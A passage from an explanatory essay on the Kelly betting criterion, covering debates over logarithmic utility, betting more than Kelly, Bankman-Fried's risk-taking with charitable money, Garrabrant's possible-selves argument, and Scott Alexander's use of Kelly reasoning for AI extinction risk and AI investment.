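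Before writing the reply, Demski had hoped for a better argument, which was that a long series of future bets might make almost any cautious person act as if their utility were logarithmic. Future bets can change what money is worth now. If you need $5 for the bus, $2.50 is useless by itself, but it becomes worth having if you can place a fair double-or-nothing bet, which gives you an even chance of getting home.

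But a theorem by the economist Jan Mossin, which SimonM had cited, rules this out as a general argument. With power utility (the constant relative risk aversion described above), the expected utility of a series of independent bets is a product of one factor per bet, so a bettor with γ = 2 should stake about half Kelly whether there is one bet left or a thousand. SimonM says the theorem covers a wide class of utility functions. Demski notes that Mossin considered the class narrow, containing only logarithmic and power functions, but even a narrow class is enough to show that not everyone converges on Kelly.

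Demski accepts one argument that doesn't depend on utility, which is SimonM's claim that no other strategy can beat Kelly more than half the time. This matters to someone who wants to be richer than their rivals. Thorp's analysis shows that the claim is false for short games, though Kelly's advantage over rivals does appear in longer ones. On one flip of the 60% coin, anyone who stakes slightly more than Kelly finishes ahead of the Kelly bettor 60% of the time. Over two flips, someone who stakes slightly less finishes ahead 64% of the time, because they trail only after two heads.

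The economist Paul Samuelson made Demski's main objection decades earlier. Ziemba, who defends Kelly investing, concedes that maximising the average logarithm is optimal only for logarithmic utility, which I think settles the theoretical point.

Full Kelly is best only for people with roughly logarithmic utility, and neither side has shown that everyone should have that kind of utility. Demski still calls Kelly a decent rule of thumb, because other evidence suggests that people value money roughly logarithmically. SimonM's practical position also still holds, because someone who doesn't know their utility function can want a way of betting that they can repeat without risking ruin.

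### The case for betting more than Kelly

The same reasoning can justify betting more than Kelly. A bettor with γ below 1 should do so, and several of Mowshowitz's eight conditions favor a larger stake when they fail. For example, he says that someone trying to make a profit with a one-cent bankroll shouldn't build it up carefully. Reaching a dollar would take seven doublings, so it makes more sense to bet it all and walk away after a loss.

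*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, a LessWrong post of 23 March 2026, applies this to people with ordinary savings. In its example, a rich eccentric offers to flip two fair coins and pay even money on any stake unless both land heads. The chance of winning is 75%, so the Kelly stake is half of everything you own. The post argues that this is too timid for most of its readers, though most people find it far too aggressive. Under the logarithmic utility that Kelly betting maximizes, losing everything is infinitely bad, but a young doctor with no savings isn't infinitely badly off, since she has a career ahead of her and probably some family to fall back on.

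The post therefore counts future earnings as wealth. If they add 20% to what you own now, the Kelly stake is half of 120%, or 60% of your current wealth. If they are worth at least as much as your current wealth, the stake is all of your current wealth.

It also compares keeping $10,000 for certain with a coin flip between $100 and $1 million. Logarithmic utility ranks the two equally if that money is all you will ever have. If you will also earn $500,000 in the future, the flip is as good as keeping about $366,000.

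One reader replied that this is still Kelly betting with a larger figure for wealth, and the author accepted that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. Much of the apparent conflict with Mowshowitz comes from using different figures for wealth, since he was setting a limit for a bankroll that the bettor can't replenish. Someone who owns $100,000 and sets aside $5,000 for betting stakes $1,000 on the 60% coin at full Kelly, which is 1% of their total wealth and a twentieth of the Kelly stake on that total.

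However, future earnings aren't as good as cash, because they are uncertain and most people need much of them to live on. Another reader suggested that the author would be less cavalier if the bet also put those earnings at risk, and the author agreed that going all in would then be a mistake.

A reader asked about Mowshowitz and SimonM, who consider even the Kelly stake reckless. The author praised SimonM's analysis, especially the point that real bettors don't know their edge, and said that most people in a busy prediction market misjudge their edge, which is actually negative. The author advises usually avoiding such markets and taking more risk where nobody competent is betting against you, for example by hiring a tutor or asking for a higher salary before accepting a job.

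## Kelly reasoning applied to charity and to the development of AI

People who gamble with money meant for charity aren't risking their own comfort, so they lack the usual reason for caution. A second million dollars adds much less to a rich person's life than the first, but it may buy just as many vaccines. Sam Bankman-Fried, who planned to give away nearly all of the fortune he made from FTX, concluded that a donor should care mainly about the average result.

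### Gambling with charitable money

In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, Bankman-Fried argued that doing good has no diminishing returns. He accepted that spending money on it might, but guessed that the world could usefully absorb at least $100 billion before a donor risked running out of good things to fund. He founded FTX on this reasoning, even though his trading firm, Alameda Research, was already doing well. He gave the exchange a 20% chance of any success, which was higher than anyone else at the company did. But the biggest exchanges earned a few billion dollars a year, so a one in five chance of joining them looked valuable.

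The economist Tyler Cowen tested an extreme case of this view in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). He described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing it, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wanted the two Earths to be in separate universes, since people might otherwise have settled the second planet anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know the offer was real. Apart from those doubts, he accepted the game. Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

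After ten rounds, there is a one in 840 chance that 1,024 Earths exist, and otherwise none do, so the average is 1.22 Earths. After a hundred rounds, the average is about seven Earths, but the chance that any exist is below one in 10^29. If a Kelly bettor could stake part of a planet, they would risk 2% of it per round.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Mowshowitz wrote in *Sadly, FTX* (2022) that Bankman-Fried had defended stakes above Kelly in Twitter threads. He argues that even someone who values every dollar equally, rather than having logarithmic utility, should not have run Alameda as Bankman-Fried did. Alameda took loans that lenders could recall at short notice and put the money into investments that it couldn't sell quickly. Many of these would lose value whenever the crypto market fell, which was when the lenders would want their money back. Mowshowitz calls this both "horrible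 ethics" and a bad calculation of expected value.

He also says that FTX took about $10 billion of its customers' money, some of it to bail out Alameda. The collapse is therefore poor evidence about the effects of overbetting alone, because the Kelly criterion applies to a bettor's own bankroll and can't justify betting other people's deposits.

Other writers separated Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk from his ethics. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin treats the belief in betting more than Kelly as one of several odd views about risk at FTX, and distinguishes these views from effective altruism and utilitarianism. In *The Tragedy of SBF*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls wishing he had met Bankman-Fried as a student and persuaded him to treat utility as logarithmic in money.

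### Whose bankroll a donor is betting

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written after the collapse, recommends betting 0.2 to 0.5 of the Kelly amount on personal risks but accepts risk neutrality for small donors, who could bet everything they plan to donate on a 51% chance of doubling it. The largest donors should be more careful, because the second $100 million spent on AI safety research buys much less than the first.

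The post illustrates risk neutrality with a town where a parasite will kill all 1,024 residents. A donor has one gold coin, which is enough to cure one person, and a pharmacist offers a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning. If the donor keeps playing until the coins run out or there are enough for everyone, each resident has a 1 in 840 chance of survival. If the donor cures one person immediately, each resident's chance is 1 in 1,024.

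A reader pointed out that the answer changes if the donor can choose the size of each bet and play for as long as they like. Betting cautiously with whole coins has about a 1 in 26 chance of saving the entire town. Being able to split the coin into a hundred pieces raises the chance to above 94%. The donor still values every life equally, but there are only 1,024 lives to save, so an enormous win is of no use and the donor has good reason to avoid going broke.

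Bankman-Fried's $100 billion ceiling can also favor small stakes. A donor with a real edge and plenty of time is more likely to reach it by betting small, even if every dollar below it does equal good. Staking everything makes more sense when time is short or the only choice is all or nothing.

The same reader explained that small donors can be bolder because their donations are a tiny part of the bankroll of the cause they support. If a cause has $100 million, the Kelly stake on a 51% coin is $2 million, so a donor who bets $10,000 is risking one two-hundredth of that. But if a thousand such donors bet on the same coin, together they stake $10 million, which is five times Kelly. Bankman-Fried, by contrast, was the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist projects when 80,000 Hours interviewed him, so gambling his whole fortune meant gambling much of the movement's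 money.

### Garrabrant's possible selves

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies the theory of rational agents, gave another defense of Kelly betting in "Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority" (2022), one that doesn't need repeated bets. He had planned a series of essays on related ideas for that December, and he finished it hurriedly in a week because of FTX.

Suppose you have $100 and can bet at even money on either side of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Garrabrant imagines two possible versions of you, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. If you only want the highest average payoff, you bet all $100 on heads, which leaves the tails version with nothing. He suggests instead treating $60 as belonging to the heads version, who bets it on heads, and $40 as belonging to the tails version, who bets it on tails. The bets partly cancel, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads,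 which is the Kelly stake. *KellyBench* gives the general form of this rule, in which a Kelly bettor divides the bankroll among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

This way of betting gives the same result whether people act separately or as a group. Garrabrant adds a friend with $100 who thinks tails has a 90% chance and so bets $80 on it. Combined with your $20 on heads, that makes a net bet of $60 on tails. A third person, who has $200 and trusts you both equally, puts tails at 65% and also bets $60 on it. If everyone staked everything on the likelier side, your bet and your friend's would cancel, but the third person would bet all $200 on tails, with none of the money reflecting the 35% chance they give heads.

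If a winning dollar earns only 95 cents, betting on both sides wastes money. Garrabrant instead has the selves bargain using a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the outcome with the largest product of their gains, weighted here by probability. Maximising that product is the same as maximising the average logarithm of wealth. For the 60% coin, this means betting about $18 on heads. The heads version ends with $117, the same as if both sides had placed their bets, but the tails version ends with $82 instead of $78.

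Similarly, he explains half Kelly as following your own view with half of your money and deferring to the market with the other half, which you don't bet. Unlike someone who averages the two probabilities and updates on the results, he keeps the halves equal even after his own view has made money, because he doesn't fully trust himself to learn from his record.

A risk-neutral bettor can reply that only one of these selves will exist, and that the other has no claim to the money. For people who already find it unfair to ruin some of their possible selves, Garrabrant's argument offers a reason to bet Kelly. The argument also gives each of those selves a veto, because the product is zero if any of them would be left with nothing, however unlikely that self is to exist.

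### Alexander's argument about technology

Scott Alexander's "Kelly Bets On Civilization", published in March 2023 on his blog Astral Codex Ten, applies the Kelly criterion to humanity as a whole. It responds to Aaronson, who had warned that opponents of AI might repeat the mistake of the activists who fought nuclear power.

Alexander agrees that technology has been a great bet. People who invent fuels, refrigerants and medicines sometimes cause harm, but the world is far better off than if nobody had tried. He also thinks excessive caution about nuclear power and new housing did a lot of damage.

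His next premise is that you never stake everything, even on a great bet. His example is a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and pays even money, for which the Kelly stake is half the bankroll. A gambler who stakes everything on every flip has a one in 100,000 chance of having any money left after 40 flips, though they would then have a trillion times what they started with.

Finally, he argues that developing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything. If humanity took ten such gambles, each with a 50% chance of survival, it would have one chance in 1,024 of surviving them all. By contrast, it could survive many failed medicines and dangerous fuels.

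The second premise depends on an unstated assumption about how people value outcomes. Alexander asks readers to suppose that every extra dollar is worth the same to them. Several replied that they should then stake everything each time, as Demski had argued in *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility*. People who recoil from Alexander's all-or-nothing gambler don't value outcomes that way, and the essay's argument depends on their feeling similarly about the future of civilisation.

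### What a logarithm does with extinction

Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a strict Kelly bettor rejects any chance of losing everything, however small. At even money with a 99.9% chance of winning, the formula stakes 99.8% of the bankroll. If the bankroll were everything civilisation has, the bettor would risk losing all but a five-hundredth of it, but would not stake the remainder for any prize.

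The rule also gives no way to choose between two options that both carry some risk of extinction. This is a serious problem because doing nothing carries some risk too. One of Alexander's readers imagined a 10% chance that nuclear war destroys civilisation this century. If AI had a 5% chance of destroying it but otherwise reduced the danger from war to 2%, building AI would lower the total risk from 10% to about 7%, but the average logarithm would be minus infinity either way. You could repair the rule by choosing the option with the lowest total risk of extinction, which in this example would mean building the AI.

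Another fix is to give extinction a very low value instead of zero. The table shows the highest risk a logarithmic bettor would then accept in a single all-or-nothing gamble when the alternative is to keep what they have for certain.

| Value left after the catastrophe | Success doubles the value | Success multiplies it by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 4.8% | 33% |
| One trillionth | 2.4% | 20% |
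| 10^-100 | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |

The acceptable risk depends heavily on a figure that nobody knows how to choose. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the same decision without the Kelly criterion and also allows a small risk in exchange for a large benefit. Its hypothetical planner is somewhat more risk-averse than a logarithmic bettor. If AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, the planner develops it only when the immediate, one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%, which is a strict limit.

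Alexander doesn't apply the rule literally either, since he allows tiny risks of destroying the world. So whether to rule out a technology that could kill everyone depends on how likely it is to do so, and the readers who disagreed with him mostly disagreed about that probability.

One critic wrote that opposing AI research makes sense if the chance of a killer AI is 50-50, but not if it is one in a million. Another noted that opponents of nuclear power probably gave similarly frightening odds. Alexander's side has a good reply to the first objection. Someone who gives 10% weight to the 50-50 estimate and 90% to the one-in-a-million estimate gets an average risk of about 5%, so even a little trust in the pessimists makes the gamble look bad. The second objection is harder to answer because it gives a reason to doubt that the pessimists deserve even that much weight.

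His case is stronger when gambles are repeated, because ten gambles with a 1% risk each carry a combined risk of nearly 10%, and a hundred carry a combined risk of 63%. A risk limit that looks reasonable for one technology may be much too high if people apply it to every new one.

### Staking a fraction of such a bet

Several of Alexander's readers thought society could limit its risk by developing AI in stages, as a cautious gambler does by staking less money. One described the chess program Stockfish, the image generator Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT as separate bets, and said that under the Kelly criterion society should make larger bets as long as they kept turning out well.

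But dividing a project into stages doesn't automatically reduce the stake. If a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, splitting it into ten equally risky steps of about 1.05% each still gives a 10% risk in total. Stages help when people learn something between them and are willing to stop. Suppose one design in ten is lethal and small trials expose 80% of the lethal ones. Abandoning the designs that the trials expose reduces the risk to 2%. The trials won't help much if dangerous behaviour appears only in systems more capable than those tested.

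In AI development, the closest equivalent to a fractional stake is a limit on how much harm a failure could do. A company can test a system where it cannot affect the outside world, or release it to a few users first. These measures reduce the stake if the limits hold. But once a system could cause a catastrophe that nobody survives, everything is at stake, and the company can only reduce the probability of that catastrophe.

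Another reader objected that a gambler can walk away from a casino, but if one developer declines to build AI, someone else may build it anyway. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% when a careful developer stays out and 8% when it joins in, staying out raises the risk. Alexander could answer that humanity should act as one bettor and agree to stop. That might well be the best outcome, but the Kelly criterion assumes a bettor who controls the whole stake, and the agreement would have to create that bettor. The reader thought this would require persuading every major power to hold back and assuring each that its rivals were doing the same.

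A less convincing objection is that refusing a technology is also a 100% bet, because society gives up all of its benefits. People who postpone a technology usually keep what they already have and can change their minds later, which isn't true after extinction. Delay still does harm, though, if the technology would have prevented another disaster in the meantime.

### Forecasts and spending

Forecasters have also applied the case for fractional Kelly outside betting. *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2023) is a debate about when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Ege Erdil's was 40. Erdil defended his reluctance to be swayed by particular arguments with a "fractional Kelly betting heuristic", meaning that he deferred partly to the market, as SimonM recommends.

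Erdil gave a 50% chance that a model based on growth in computing power captured most of what mattered. If he had fully trusted it, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra. He put little weight on actual market prices, because he found it hard to say what they would look like if investors expected powerful AI soon. Without a market price to move towards, a forecaster who doubts a model has to choose an alternative estimate, and Erdil chose a much longer wait for powerful AI. Another participant thought building models and debating them was a better guide than distrusting surprising conclusions.

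Spending on AI is closer to an ordinary Kelly problem, because a company can choose how much to invest. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel discusses an argument by a commentator he calls Gary, who applies the Kelly criterion to the largest cloud companies' AI investments. By one estimate, this spending is on course to take up about 94% of their operating cash flow.

At even money, the Kelly criterion would recommend staking 94% of a bankroll only if the chance of winning were 97%. But a company's bankroll is larger than its annual cash flow, because it also includes the assets the company already owns and the profits it can expect later. Data centres keep some value even if AI disappoints, so the companies wouldn't lose the whole stake. Borrowing makes their position riskier, since a company that has to repay its lenders can go bankrupt before a good investment pays off. To show that the companies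 are betting more than Kelly recommends, a critic would need to estimate how much of their total wealth they could lose and how likely that loss is.
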